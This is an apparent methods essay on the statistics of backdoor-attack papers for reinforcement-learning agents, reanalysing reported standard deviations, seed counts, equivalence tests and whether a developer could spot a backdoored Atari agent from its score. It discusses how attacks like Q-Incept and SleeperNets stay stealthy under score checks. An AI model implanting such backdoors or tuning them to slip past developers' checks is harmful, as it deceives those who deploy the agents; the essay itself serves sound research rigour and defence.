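Rathbun and colleagues write in the captions of the Daze paper's main tables that they computed averages and standard deviations over "100 trajectories and 5 training seeds". They may have averaged each agent's games and then taken the standard deviation (σ) of the five averages, or they may have pooled all the games and taken the σ of the whole set. It is also unclear whether each agent played 100 games or 20. The σ of the pooled games can be several times larger, and only the σ of the five averages measures how much training runs differ.

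### Variation between agents and between games

An agent's score in one game has three parts:

score = overall mean + seed effect + episode effect

The overall mean is what the training method produces on average. The seed effect is how far one agent's long-run average lies above or below that mean, and it is the same in every game the agent plays. The episode effect is the chance variation in a single game.

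Let σ_seed and σ_episode be the standard deviations of the two effects. If a team trains n agents and each plays m games, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the overall average is

variance of the average = σ_seed² / n + σ_episode² / (n × m)

The standard error is the square root of this variance. Playing more games per agent reduces only the second term. The table shows the effect for a hypothetical case in which σ_seed is 30 points and σ_episode is 100.

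| Agents | Games per agent | Total games | Variance from seeds | Variance from episodes | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 100 | 180 | 100 | 16.7 |
| 5 | 100 | 500 | 180 | 20 | 14.1 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 50,000 | 180 | 0.2 | 13.4 |
| 20 | 25 | 500 | 45 | 20 | 8.1 |
| 50 | 10 | 500 | 18 | 20 | 6.2 |

With five agents, playing a hundred times as many games lowers the standard error only from 14.1 to 13.4, because more games from the same five agents add very little information about agents trained with other seeds. Spreading the original 500 games over 20 agents lowers the standard error to 8.1.

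Researchers use few seeds because training takes a lot of computation. Each Breakout agent in the Daze experiments trained for 15 million steps, equivalent to 10,000 games of 1,500 steps each.

With five agents playing 100 games each, the five averages in this example would have a σ of about 32 points, and the 500 pooled games would have a σ of about 104. Treating the pooled games as independent trials would give a standard error of 104/√500, or 4.7, which is a third of the true figure.

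### Which σ do the papers report?

The code in EthanRath's *Backdoors-In-RL*, which implements SleeperNets, Q-Incept, TrojDRL and BadRL, might show what σ describes. The instructions name a script that exports the results, but they don't define σ.

The tables give better evidence, because an attack success rate (ASR) can't be below 0% or above 100%, and this limits how large σ can be. Suppose n agents have ASRs x₁ to xₙ with mean x̄. The usual σ for a small sample divides by n − 1, so

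σ² = (Σx² − n x̄²) / (n − 1) ≤ (n² x̄² − n x̄²) / (n − 1) = n x̄²

The inequality holds because the squares of non-negative numbers can't add up to more than the square of their sum, which here is n x̄. Therefore σ is at most √n times the mean. It reaches this limit only if all agents but one are at zero.

For five agents, the standard deviation can be at most √5, or 2.236, times the mean. In the Q-Incept paper, Rathbun and colleagues report an ASR of 4.42% with a σ of 9.88% for TrojDRL on Frogger, a ratio of 2.235. If σ is the standard deviation over five seeds, one agent had an ASR of about 22% and the other four had 0%.

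Other definitions of σ fit the reported ratio badly. Dividing by n instead of n − 1 would lower the limit to 2, which is below that ratio. If σ were computed over 500 pooled games, the ratio could be anything up to about 22, and a value of almost exactly √5 would be a coincidence.

The same limit applies to misses, so σ is also at most √n times (100% − mean). With five agents, two more results in the Q-Incept paper are within 0.05 percentage points of this limit. SleeperNets has an ASR of 86.96% (σ 29.12%) on Safety Car, a simulated robot car, and Q-Incept has 93.21% (σ 15.13%) on CAGE-2, a simulation of defending a computer network. Given three such matches, the ASR σ in that paper is almost certainly the spread between five agents.

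The evidence for the SleeperNets paper is even stronger. On a bitcoin-trading task, one setting of the attack had an ASR of 66.7% and a σ of 57.7%. A large pool of values between 0% and 100% with that mean can't have a σ above √(0.667 × 0.333), or 47.1%. Three agents with ASRs of 100%, 100% and 0% would have exactly the reported mean and σ.

Benign returns have no upper limit of this kind, but Rathbun and colleagues presumably calculated σ for them in the same way. In the Daze paper, clean agents average 476.5 points on Breakout with a σ of 9.4. One brick in the top rows is worth 7 points, and scores from individual games are rarely so close together, so 9.4 is almost certainly the spread of the agents' averages.

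### When some agents learn the backdoor and others don't

When σ is close to its limit, the mean and σ together show roughly what each agent did. The next table applies this to results from the SleeperNets and Q-Incept papers.

| Attack and task | Seeds | ASR (σ) | Individual ASRs that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL, Frogger, limited rewards | 5 | 4.42% (9.88%) | 22%, 0%, 0%, 0%, 0% |
| SleeperNets, Safety Car, limited rewards | 5 | 86.96% (29.12%) | 35%, 100%, 100%, 100%, 100% |
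| Q-Incept, CAGE-2 | 5 | 93.21% (15.13%) | 66%, 100%, 100%, 100%, 100% |
| TrojDRL, Car Racing | 3 | 73.0% (46.7%) | 19%, 100%, 100% |
| SleeperNets, bitcoin trading, one setting | 3 | 66.7% (57.7%) | 0%, 100%, 100% |
| Q-Incept, Pacman, lower poisoning rate | 5 | 60.1% (46.1%) | 10%, 10%, 94%, 94%, 94% (one possibility) |

The last row is less certain because five agents with a mean of 60.1% could have a σ as high as 54.6%, so several combinations fit. A related inequality still shows that the agents differed widely:

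σ² ≤ n / (n − 1) × (highest − mean) × (mean − lowest)

The lowest ASR must have been below 18%, because the highest can't exceed 100%, and the highest must have been above 88%, because the lowest can't be negative. Probably none of the five agents had an ASR near the average of 60.1%.

With a split like this, an attacker gets either a good backdoor or almost none, depending on the seed. If every agent had an ASR of 60%, the attacker could count on a mediocre backdoor in any of them. Researchers could show the split by reporting how many agents passed a fixed standard, as Ashcraft and colleagues did for Randomized LavaWorld.

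In the appendix to the SleeperNets paper, Rathbun and colleagues report a benign return ratio of 26.6% for TrojDRL in Car Racing, with a σ of 62.2%. Three non-negative ratios with that mean could have a σ of at most 46.1%, so at least one agent must have had a negative return. This is possible because Car Racing deducts a small amount from the score for every frame. For example, two agents at about −9% of the clean return and one at about 98% would give roughly the reported mean and σ.

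If the two agents that drove badly were the two with an ASR of 100%, they may have learned to always turn right, even without the trigger. The third agent, with an ASR of 19%, would have driven well because the attack had failed on it. Its results were similar to the averages at the weaker setting, where the attack also failed. On this reading, the stronger setting never produced an agent that both drove well and responded to the trigger.

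That reading depends on the appendix being correct. In the main table, the same mean of 26.6% has a σ of only 26.1%, and several other return ratios in the paper also appear twice with the same mean but a different σ. The σ for ASR is nearly the same in both tables, so Rathbun and colleagues probably used the same agents and calculated the spread of their returns in two ways, perhaps over different stretches of training.

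A split can also change what a low benign return implies about stealth. In a robot task called Intersection, SleeperNets adapted to continuous actions had an average return of 158.6 (σ 137.7), against 238.4 (σ 2.1) for clean agents. Rathbun and colleagues conclude that the drop makes the attack easy to detect. But four agents at about 220 and one at about −88 would give the same figures, if the task allows negative returns. The attack would then be easy to detect in one agent out of five and much harder to detect in the rest.

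### Using the limit to find errors

Some published pairs of mean and σ are impossible. The Daze paper reports an ASR of 99.9% with a σ of 3.1% for Daze on Frogger. Allowing for rounding, the true mean could be as low as 99.85%. Since ASR cannot exceed 100%, the σ of five agents with that mean could be at most √5 × 0.15%, or about 0.3%.

The 3.1% is more likely a misprint than a different kind of σ, since TrojDRL's result two rows further down in the same column also has a σ of 3.1%. If each time step counts as a hit or a miss and the mean is 99.9%, the σ of the individual steps is about 3.2%, but the other results in the same row don't fit that definition. On Q\*bert, where Daze's ASR is 99.3%, the σ of individual steps would be about 8%, and the table gives 0.2%.

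A second case involves Waiter, a task in which a robot carries a ball to a table. The adapted SleeperNets attack has an ASR of 74.5% there, with a σ of 49.4%. Because no ASR exceeds 100%, the σ of n agents is at most

√[ n / (n − 1) × mean × (1 − mean) ]

For five agents this gives 48.7%, slightly less than the reported figure, and for a large pool of games it gives 43.6%. The reported figure would fit four agents, three with ASRs of about 99% and one close to 0%, but not two or three agents. The caption gives five seeds, so perhaps one run is missing from this result, or one of the two numbers is wrong.

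SleeperNets reports in its appendix that TrojDRL had an ASR of 17.3% with a σ of 51.5% on the motorway-merging task at the weaker setting. With that mean, σ could be at most 30% across three agents, or 38% across a large pool of games. No number of agents could give a σ of 51.5%, so this must be a misprint.

An average can be correct even if the σ beside it is wrong. For example, Daze's ASR of 99.9% on Frogger is in line with its results on the other games. But a reader can't calculate a meaningful standard error for that cell.

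A σ can also help identify a copied result. In the Daze paper, clean agents trained with PPO on Hopper, a one-legged robot task, average 2085.4 (σ 287.0). Clean agents trained with a different algorithm, TD3, have exactly the same average and σ. On another robot task, Half-Cheetah, TD3's clean agents score about eight times as much as PPO's, so identical results on Hopper are not credible. The TD3 baseline was probably copied from the PPO table, which would explain why Daze's TD3 agents appear to outscore clean ones by 58%.

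### Standard deviation, standard error and confidence interval

σ is the spread between agents, so a reader can use it to work out how uncertain the average is. The table uses the clean agents on Frogger, which average 380.4 points with a σ of 89.1.

| Quantity | Calculation for five agents | Result | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | σ | 89.1 points | How far a typical agent is from the average |
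| Standard error | σ / √5 | 39.8 points | How far the average of five typically is from the true average |
| 95% confidence interval | mean ± 2.78 × standard error | 270 to 491 points | A range that would contain the true average in 95% of repeated experiments |

The multiplier is 2.78 rather than the usual 1.96 because five seeds give only a rough estimate of σ. With three seeds it rises to 4.30. The 95% interval therefore extends 1.24σ on each side of the average for five seeds and 2.48σ for three. Treating "± σ" as the margin of error underestimates the uncertainty in both cases, and by much more in the SleeperNets paper, which used three seeds.

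An estimate of σ from five agents is unreliable. If the scores follow a bell curve, the true value could plausibly be between about 0.6 and 2.9 times the estimate. For the clean Frogger agents, this range is 53 to 256 points.

Two results for the Daze attack on Hopper show how much five-seed figures can vary. Rathbun and colleagues report one in a main table and the other in an appendix, both with a 1% poisoning rate and the same strength setting.

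| Daze on Hopper | Benign return (σ) | Compared with clean average of 2085.4 | ASR (σ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main table | 2321.5 (344.8) | +11% | 94.1% (2.05%) |
| Appendix | 1926.3 (129.2) | −8% | 92.44% (4.32%) |

The ASRs are close, but the returns differ by 395 points. A reader would conclude from the first result that Daze improves the agent and from the second that it damages it. The standard deviations of the returns also differ by a factor of 2.7. The captions give 100 trajectories and five seeds for both results, so the most likely explanation is that Rathbun and colleagues trained two separate sets of agents.

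In the same appendix, they vary the poisoning rate and the attack's strength, and conclude that in all but one extreme case the benign returns are "within a standard deviation" of the clean average. Several returns are more than a standard deviation above that average, so the statement is true only of returns that fell below it. A standard deviation is also the wrong threshold for comparing two averages. Suppose an attack lowered the true average return on Hopper by 250 points, or 12% of the clean return, and both kinds of agent had a standard deviation of 287. The average of five backdoored agents would still pass this check more than half of the time. With more seeds it would pass even more often, because both averages would settle near their true values, 250 points apart, while the permitted gap would stay at 287.

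Confidence intervals of this kind also fail when the agents split into successes and failures. For TrojDRL's 4.42% on Frogger, the formula gives a range from −7.8% to 16.7%, but an ASR can't be negative. When all five agents reach 100%, σ is zero and the interval has no width, as if the attack were certain to work. But if each training run had only a 55% chance of succeeding, all five would still succeed about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). Five successes out of five therefore don't rule out, at the usual 95% level, a failure rate as high as 45% across training runs. With three out of three, the failure rate could be as high as 63%.

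### Best settings and peak rates

A standard error also assumes that researchers don't choose which results to report based on how good they are. Reporting the better of two settings breaks that assumption.

If both settings are equally good, reporting the better result creates an upward bias of 0.56 standard errors. The better of two results equals their average plus half the gap between them, and the average gap is 1.13 times the standard error of each result, the same factor as for two agents trained from different seeds. With three agents per setting and a σ of 10 percentage points, the standard error is 5.8 points and the bias is 3.3 points.

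In the main table of the SleeperNets paper, the results for TrojDRL and BadRL come from the better of two reward sizes. For SleeperNets, Rathbun and colleagues also tried three values, at each reward size, for how strongly the attack cancels out later rewards, so its results come from the best of six settings. Reporting the best of six equally good settings introduces a bias of 1.27 standard errors.

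This may explain SleeperNets' lead in benign return on Safety Car. The six settings had benign return ratios of 96.5%, 77.7%, 86.8%, 77.7%, 73.6% and 94.0%. The main table reports the highest, 96.5%, against 81.3% for TrojDRL and 83.6% for BadRL. But the six ratios average 84.4%, about the same as the competitors' best results. Their standard deviation is 9.5 points, so if the settings differed only by chance, we would expect the best of six to be about 12 points above the average, at 96.4%. SleeperNets' advantage in ASR on this task is unaffected, because all six settings reached 100%.

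Reporting a peak can produce a larger bias. *Fox in the Henhouse*, a 2026 conference paper, presents an attack on a developer who trains an agent alongside one downloaded from a third party. The downloaded agent implants the backdoor through its behaviour in ordinary play. The abstract gives a "peak attack success rate exceeding 90%" with 3% of the training data corrupted, but doesn't specify whether the peak is over moments in training, agents, settings or tasks.

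Each of these would mean something different. If a backdoor's ASR varied around 80% during training with a standard deviation of 8 points, the highest of 20 independent readings would average about 95%. If the peak is the best of several agents, it could exceed the average by even more. Q-Incept's 60.1% on Pacman would become a peak of at least 88%, and the bitcoin-trading result of 66.7% would become 100%.

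A peak is still a fair measure of the threat from an attacker who can test several agents and release only the best one, because that attacker will achieve something close to the peak. It is a poor measure of the threat from an attacker who gets only one attempt. To measure that threat, researchers can choose the best setting, then train new agents at that setting from fresh seeds and report the average of the new agents' results.

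## How many training seeds are needed to show that a backdoor costs no performance?

The number of seeds needed depends mostly on how much clean agents vary from one seed to the next. Five seeds per group can be enough to rule out a loss of more than 10% of the clean return on Breakout, but it would take about 220 on Pacman. Both estimates use the Atari table in the Daze paper (Rathbun et al.), which reports five seeds for each result. They assume that σ is the spread between the five agents' averages.

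### Why "no significant difference" doesn't show equality

A significance test gives a p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two groups are in fact equal. Researchers usually call a difference significant when p is below 0.05. A higher p-value means that the data are compatible with no difference, but they may be equally compatible with a large one.

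*How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) compares two versions of the training algorithm DDPG on Half-Cheetah, a running-robot task. With five seeds each, the versions averaged 3,523 and 4,905 points, a gap of 39%, but p was 0.1. Someone hoping to show that the two were equal could have stopped there and reported no significant difference. Colas and colleagues instead calculated that five seeds had a 51% chance of missing a real gap of that size. With ten seeds each, the averages were 3,690 and 5,323, and p fell to 0.0037.

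With five seeds, a test can also find a difference where none exists. In the same paper, two groups of five agents trained with identical code differed with a p-value of 0.031. The two groups of identically trained agents in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* differed with a p-value of 0.0016.

A test's power is the probability that it detects a real difference. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, estimated power by simulating each kind of experiment 10,000 times. They recommend Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different spreads. When scores followed a bell curve, this test detected a true difference of one standard deviation only 27% of the time with five seeds per group and 12% of the time with three.

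On Pacman, the standard deviation of the clean agents' returns is 38% of their average return. An attack that reduced the average return by 38% would therefore be reported as "not significantly different" almost three times out of four. Training fewer agents would make that result even more likely, so researchers who collect less evidence would find it easier to claim that a backdoor does not reduce performance.

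The "within a standard deviation" rule that Rathbun and colleagues applied to Hopper has a similar flaw, because it is most lenient on games where clean agents' scores vary most. Clean Pacman agents average 628.7 points with a standard deviation of 236.5, so any average between 392 and 865 would pass. Agents backdoored with Q-Incept pass with an average of 457.1, 27% below the clean average. On Breakout, where the clean standard deviation is only 9.4 points, they fail with a drop of 4%.

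### How an equivalence test works

An equivalence test starts from the assumption that clean and backdoored agents differ meaningfully, and requires evidence that they don't. Before training the agents, researchers choose a margin, the largest difference in return they are willing to ignore, such as 10% of the clean return. After training, they calculate a confidence interval for the difference. If the whole interval lies inside the margin, they can conclude that the two groups are equivalent for practical purposes. If part of it lies outside, the experiment hasn't shown equivalence, even when the interval includes zero.

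With too few seeds, the confidence interval is too wide to show equivalence. Medicines regulators apply the same reasoning to generic drugs, typically requiring the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of drug levels in the blood, generic to original, to lie between 80% and 125%.

A developer who worries only about lost points needs only the one-sided version of the test, called a non-inferiority test. The largest loss in the interval must be smaller than the margin, and any gain is acceptable. Under the formal definition of stealth, gains count against a backdoor as well as losses, so the two-sided version is needed.

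Researchers have to fix the margin before they see the results, because otherwise they could choose one just wide enough to contain the confidence interval. They also have to choose a confidence level. A 90% interval corresponds to the usual 5% error rate for an equivalence test, and a 95% interval is stricter.

### Pacman and Breakout

Training runs of clean and backdoored agents aren't paired, so both groups contribute to the uncertainty of the difference. In Welch's method, its standard error is

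SE = √(σ₁² / n₁ + σ₂² / n₂)

and the interval extends a certain number of standard errors on either side of the observed difference. That number depends on how many seeds there are and on how unequal the two spreads are.

| | Pacman | Breakout |
|---|---|---|
| Clean return (σ) | 628.7 (236.5) | 476.5 (9.4) |
| Q-Incept return (σ) | 457.1 (87.3) | 456.1 (19.7) |
| Observed loss | 171.6 points (27%) | 20.4 points (4%) |
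| Standard error of the loss | 112.7 | 9.8 |
| Standard errors on each side | 2.56 | 2.48 |
| 95% interval for the loss | −117 to 460 points | −4 to 45 points |
| Interval as a share of clean return | −19% to 73% | −1% to 9% |
| p-value | 0.19 | 0.08 |

Neither difference is significant. On Pacman, the attack might have reduced the return by nearly three-quarters or raised it by almost a fifth, whereas on Breakout the interval excludes any loss above 10% (47.7 points).

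These Pacman figures are for Q-Incept at its lower poisoning rate. At the higher rate, Rathbun and colleagues reported a return of 583.0 (σ 116.2), which reduces the observed loss to 7%, but the interval still runs from −39% to 53%. At the lower rate, the backdoor probably worked in only about three of the five agents, so their average return is even weaker evidence of how much a working backdoor lowers return.

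The next table gives the 95% interval for every attack and game in the Daze paper's Atari comparison, again as a share of the clean return. Negative numbers are gains.

| Attack | Q\*bert | Frogger | Pacman | Breakout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daze | −17% to 8% | −60% to 8% | −43% to 54% | −6% to 10.3% |
| Q-Incept | −16% to 11% | −44% to 14% | −19% to 73% | −1% to 9% |
| TrojDRL | −13% to 15% | −27% to 31% | −14% to 78% | −19% to 11% |
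| SleeperNets | −14% to 15% | −63% to 12% | −30% to 63% | −9% to 4% |

Only four of the 16 intervals exclude a loss above 10%: Daze on Q\*bert and Frogger, and Q-Incept and SleeperNets on Breakout. Of these, only the two on Breakout also exclude a gain above 10%, as the two-sided test requires. With 90% intervals, nine of the 16 would exclude a loss above 10%, none of them on Pacman.

Calculating many intervals raises the chance that at least one is wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that ordinary confidence levels become misleading when researchers compare many algorithms on many tasks. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons. Correcting for four games would raise Q-Incept's largest plausible loss on Breakout from 9% to about 12%, so Q-Incept would no longer pass on that game. A claim that an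 attack is harmless on all four games needs no correction, because it already requires every interval to pass.

The Breakout result also depends on the assumption that scores follow a bell curve. Suppose an attack completely ruined one training run in ten and left the rest unharmed. It would reduce the average return by 10%, but there is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that none of five seeds would produce a ruined agent. The interval would then be narrow and show no sign of the loss.

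The Pacman experiments mainly need more clean agents. The Q-Incept interval extends 289 points on each side of the observed loss. Pooling all 20 attacked agents and comparing them with the same five clean agents would leave that margin at about 290 points. Comparing the five Q-Incept agents with 20 clean agents would reduce it to about 137 points, if the σ values stayed the same.

### Three seeds and a ratio of 96.5%

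In the SleeperNets paper, Rathbun and colleagues write that their attack produces agents that perform "at least 96.5% as well" as an agent trained without poisoning. The 96.5% is the benign return ratio on Safety Car, the simulated robot car, with a σ of 25.4% over three seeds. If that σ is the spread between the three agents, the 95% interval extends

4.30 × 25.4 / √3 = 63 percentage points

on each side, from about 33% to 160%. The experiment is compatible with an attack that destroys two-thirds of the agent's performance. The interval would be wider still if it included the uncertainty of the clean baseline.

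Three seeds can be enough when agents perform very consistently across seeds. On the motorway-merging task, the ratio is 99.0% with a σ of 0.4%, and the interval extends one percentage point on each side. If the baseline is accurate, the attack reduced performance by at most about 2%.

### Planning the number of seeds

Researchers can estimate how many seeds they need before they start. Suppose both groups have n agents and the same standard deviation σ, and the attack truly costs nothing. The standard error of the difference is then σ × √(2/n). The upper end of a 95% interval lies 1.96 standard errors above the observed loss, which itself varies by chance. For the upper end to fall below a margin d in 80% of experiments, d must be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Solving for n gives

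n ≈ 2 × 2.80² × (σ/d)² ≈ 15.7 × (σ/d)²

The same formula gives the number of seeds that a significance test needs to detect a true difference of d with 80% power.

The following estimates for the four Atari games use the clean agents' σ. The last column shows the total training needed for a 10% margin, which is the number of seeds per group multiplied by two groups and by the length of training in the Daze experiments.

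| Game | Clean σ as a share of return | Seeds per group, 10% margin | Seeds per group, 25% margin | Training steps, 10% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 2% | 5 | 5 | 0.15 billion |
| Q\*bert | 10% | 17 | 5 | 0.5 billion |
| Frogger | 23% | 87 | 14 | 1.7 billion |
| Pacman | 38% | About 220 | 36 | 18 billion |

Where the table shows five seeds, the formula gives fewer, but it's unreliable for groups that small because one or two agents are too few to estimate σ well. For Breakout, the number of seeds also depends on the training algorithm. Unpoisoned DQN agents average 348.8 points with a σ of 47.8, so showing that an attack lowers their average score by less than 10% would take about 30 seeds per group.

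These numbers are a best case, because they apply only if the attack doesn't reduce performance and the test is one-sided. If the attack reduces performance by 5% and the margin is 10%, only half the margin remains, so the experiment needs four times as many seeds, or about 66 on Q\*bert. A two-sided test also needs about a third more seeds than the table shows, because both ends of the interval have to fall inside the margin.

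The estimate of σ is a bigger problem, because five seeds leave σ on Pacman so uncertain that the required number of seeds could be anywhere from 80 to 1,800. Colas and colleagues note that small pilot experiments underestimate σ on average. In one of their examples, an unlucky pilot with five seeds would lead researchers to plan for seven seeds when they needed 17. They advise using at least 20 seeds in the pilot and then training more agents than the formula suggests.

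Based on simulations, Colas and colleagues (2019) give a rule of thumb of about 100 seeds to detect a difference of half a standard deviation, 20 for one standard deviation, and five to ten for two. The formula gives 63, 16 and 4, so the rule includes some safety margin. A 10% loss on Pacman is only about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is smaller than the differences the rule covers.

### When every backdoor works

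The attack success rate needs a different calculation when every agent reaches 100%, because σ is then zero. One can instead count each training run as a success or a failure, for example by whether the ASR is above 95%. The reasoning that gave a lower limit of 55% for five successes in five applies to any perfect record. For n successes in n runs, the lowest chance of success per run, p, that is compatible with the record at 95% confidence is

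lowest p = 0.05^(1/n)

| Successful runs | Lowest compatible chance of success per run |
|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 37% |
| 5 of 5 | 55% |
| 10 of 10 | 74% |
| 20 of 20 | 86% |
| 59 of 59 | 95% |
| 299 of 299 | 99% |

A single failure weakens the evidence considerably. When Rathbun and colleagues limited the rewards that SleeperNets could use on Safety Car, four of the five agents probably reached an ASR of about 100%. Four successes in five are compatible with a chance of success as low as 34%.

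Counting runs across games gives a larger sample. At its higher poisoning rate, Q-Incept reached 100% attack success in all 20 Atari agents, five on each of four games. The chance that a run reaches 100%, averaged over those games, is therefore at least 86%, even if it differs from game to game. This doesn't extend to other tasks. In the same experiments, Q-Incept averaged 93% on CAGE-2 and 62% on the motorway-merging task.

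### Bootstrap intervals and interquartile means

The bootstrap is a popular way to calculate a confidence interval without assuming that scores follow a bell curve. A computer draws five scores at random from the five measured, allowing repeats, and records their average. It repeats this thousands of times and takes the range containing the middle 95% of the averages as the confidence interval. The method assumes that the sample is representative of all the agents that training could produce.

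Five scores give a poor estimate of how much results vary across training seeds. If one run in five fails, there is a 33% chance that five agents include no failure, and resampling their scores with the bootstrap can't produce one. If all five agents have an ASR of 100%, the bootstrap interval has zero width, as does the ordinary confidence interval.

Bootstrap intervals are also too narrow with so few scores. With five scores, the bootstrap interval for the mean is typically only about 63% as wide as the t interval. On Breakout, a bootstrap interval for Q-Incept's loss would run from roughly 3 to 38 points, which excludes zero, whereas Welch's method gives −4 to 45. When Colas and colleagues repeatedly compared groups of agents trained with the same algorithm, using five seeds per group, the bootstrap found a "significant" difference about 10% of the time instead of the intended 5%. They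 first advised against using it with fewer than 20 seeds, then raised the minimum to 50 after later simulations.

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives nearly the opposite advice, recommending the bootstrap for most comparisons and the t interval where its assumptions hold. But it notes that the bootstrap generally needs more data, and it illustrates the method with 30 runs. With the three or five seeds used in backdoor papers, the t interval is the safer choice, preferably reported alongside the individual scores.

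In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) pool games to make the bootstrap usable with few seeds. They rescale the scores so that different games are comparable, then resample the runs separately within each game and calculate one overall result. With five seeds on each of 26 games, the interval is based on 130 scores instead of five. In tests on up to 200 runs of one algorithm, the method worked well with ten runs per game, but the intervals were too narrow with three.

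For the overall result, Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of all the scores and averages the rest, so a few extreme scores can't dominate it. It also needs far fewer runs than the median. With the median, they needed about 25 runs per game to confirm a 25% improvement and about 100 to confirm a 10% improvement.

However, the interquartile mean is a risky measure of stealth. If an attack leaves agents unharmed on three games but reduces the scores of all five agents on a fourth to zero, a quarter of the 20 scores are zero. The interquartile mean discards those five scores and shows no loss, although the average has fallen by 25%.

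Agarwal and colleagues also describe the optimality gap, the average amount by which scores fall short of a chosen target. If the target is the clean average, the ruined game in this example raises the gap to 25%. Clean agents also have a gap, because some of them score below the clean average. On Pacman it would be about 15% of the return, so researchers should compare the attacked agents' gap with that figure, not zero.

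### Can researchers afford enough seeds?

The obvious objection to training more seeds is the compute it takes. The Atari comparison in the Daze paper covers 25 agents per game, five for each attack and five clean ones, and their training adds up to 2 billion steps. Showing that a single attack lowers performance on Pacman by less than 10% would take about nine times as much training as that whole comparison. Agarwal and colleagues note that training five agents on each of more than 50 Atari games by the standard procedure takes over 1,000 days on a graphics processor. They conclude that most research projects can't feasibly solve the problem by adding runs.

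Sharing clean agents would avoid much of the training. Every new attack needs a clean baseline, and the Q-Incept and Daze papers use the same training software on the same four games. If a research group published a few hundred clean Pacman agents, everyone who used the same settings would have a baseline with almost no uncertainty. The number of attacked agents needed would fall by half, to about 110. If Q-Incept's agents are as consistent as their σ of 87.3 suggests, 16 would be enough.

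Publishing the scores of individual runs would also help, and it takes almost no effort. Agarwal and colleagues released all of theirs and urge others to do the same, so that later researchers can combine the scores or apply better methods. The averages and standard deviations in the backdoor papers aren't enough to calculate an interquartile mean or run a stratified bootstrap.

Another option is to train each agent for fewer steps. Agarwal and colleagues trained about 13,000 agents, 100 for each of five algorithms on each of 26 games, using Atari 100k, a benchmark that limits each agent to 100,000 steps. The total was 1.3 billion steps, fewer than in the Daze comparison. But at a poisoning rate of 0.3%, an attacker would get only 300 triggered states per run, and the agents play much worse than fully trained ones. A result from Atari 100k therefore might not apply to an agent trained for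 15 million steps.

Researchers could also choose games where clean agents score consistently across training seeds, such as Breakout. But Breakout is unusually easy to attack with methods that reward the agent for obeying the trigger, so finding no performance loss there is weak evidence that there would be none in other games.

Pooling results across games makes better use of the agents already trained. With each of the four games in the Daze paper weighted equally, the benign return ratio averages 106% for Daze (95% interval roughly 91% to 120%) and 96.5% for Q-Incept (roughly 86% to 107%). Five seeds per game are therefore just enough to rule out an average loss above 10% for Daze, but not for Q-Incept.

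Pooling results across games supports only a weaker claim. Q-Incept's average combines 115% on Frogger with 73% on Pacman, and the high score on Frogger doesn't help a developer who trains a Pacman agent. Pooled results can show that an attack usually reduces performance very little, but a claim about one game still needs enough seeds on that game.

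## Could a developer who trains one agent notice the backdoor from its score?

On Pacman, agents backdoored with Q-Incept score 27% less than clean agents on average, yet a developer who trains one of them would almost never see a suspiciously low score. On Breakout, the average loss is only 4%, but more than half of the backdoored agents would have suspiciously low scores. This is because clean agents' scores vary far more across training seeds on Pacman than on Breakout.

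"Stealth" can mean that an attack doesn't make agents worse on average, or that a single agent's score doesn't reveal the backdoor. Researchers can settle whether an attack is stealthy in the first sense by training more agents. In the Q-Incept paper, Rathbun and colleagues define stealth in the first sense, by comparing expected returns, but they justify the definition with the second. They argue that if an agent still does its job, the victim is less likely to detect the attack and more likely to deploy the agent. The second sense matters in practice because, as Vyas and colleagues point out, people who evaluate a ready-made agent mostly check how well it performs.

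### How much the scores overlap

Suppose someone picks one clean agent and one backdoored agent at random. If both kinds of score follow a bell curve, the chance that the clean agent scores higher is

Φ( (clean average − backdoored average) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²) )

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the across-seed standard deviations of the two groups, and Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations above its centre. Φ(0) is 50%, so two groups with the same average give a coin toss. The Atari table in the Daze paper by Rathbun and colleagues supplies the numbers for Q-Incept:

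- Breakout: Φ(20.4 / √(9.4² + 19.7²)) = Φ(0.93), or about 83%
- Pacman: Φ(171.6 / √(236.5² + 87.3²)) = Φ(0.68), or about 75%

A loss of 4% is therefore easier to notice than a loss of 27%. At Q-Incept's higher poisoning rate, the chances are 76% and 57%, respectively.

A developer with only one agent can't make this comparison, but can choose a score below which an agent looks suspicious. A reasonable threshold is the score that only 5% of clean agents fall below, which is 461 on Breakout and 240 on Pacman. The table shows the share of each attack's agents that would fall below these thresholds.

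| Agents | Breakout: average change | Breakout: below the line | Pacman: average change | Pacman: below the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0% | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| Q-Incept | −4% | 60% | −27% | 0.6% |
| Daze | −2% | 44% | −6% | 2% |
| TrojDRL | +4% | 28% | −32% | under 0.1% |
| SleeperNets | +3% | 14% | −16% | 1% |

On Pacman, attacked agents are less likely than clean ones to have a suspiciously low score, whichever attack is used. They score less on average, but their scores also vary less, so very low scores come almost entirely from clean agents that had a bad training run. On Breakout, agents attacked with TrojDRL are more likely to have a suspiciously low score. They outscore clean agents on average, but their scores vary about six times as much, and more than a quarter of them score below a threshold that clean agents rarely miss.

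Even on Breakout, a low score is weak evidence of a backdoor if backdoors are rare. If one agent in 1,000 has a Q-Incept backdoor, then for every 1,000 agents the rule flags about 50 clean ones and, on average, 0.6 backdoored ones, so only about 1% of flagged agents are backdoored. A low score is a reason to look closer, but most developers would assume that training had gone badly and run it again.

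### Variation hides the attack from both sides

The wide intervals for Pacman in the previous section and the low detection rate in this table both come mainly from the clean agents' σ of 236.5. A σ this large makes it harder for a developer to notice the backdoor and for a researcher to prove that the attack is harmless.

A researcher can reduce this uncertainty by training more agents. With 100 agents of each kind, the standard error of the difference on Pacman would shrink to about 25 points, and a loss of 172 points would be too large to attribute to chance. But a developer who trains one agent would be no better able to notice the attack from its score, because the scores of individual agents would overlap as much as before.

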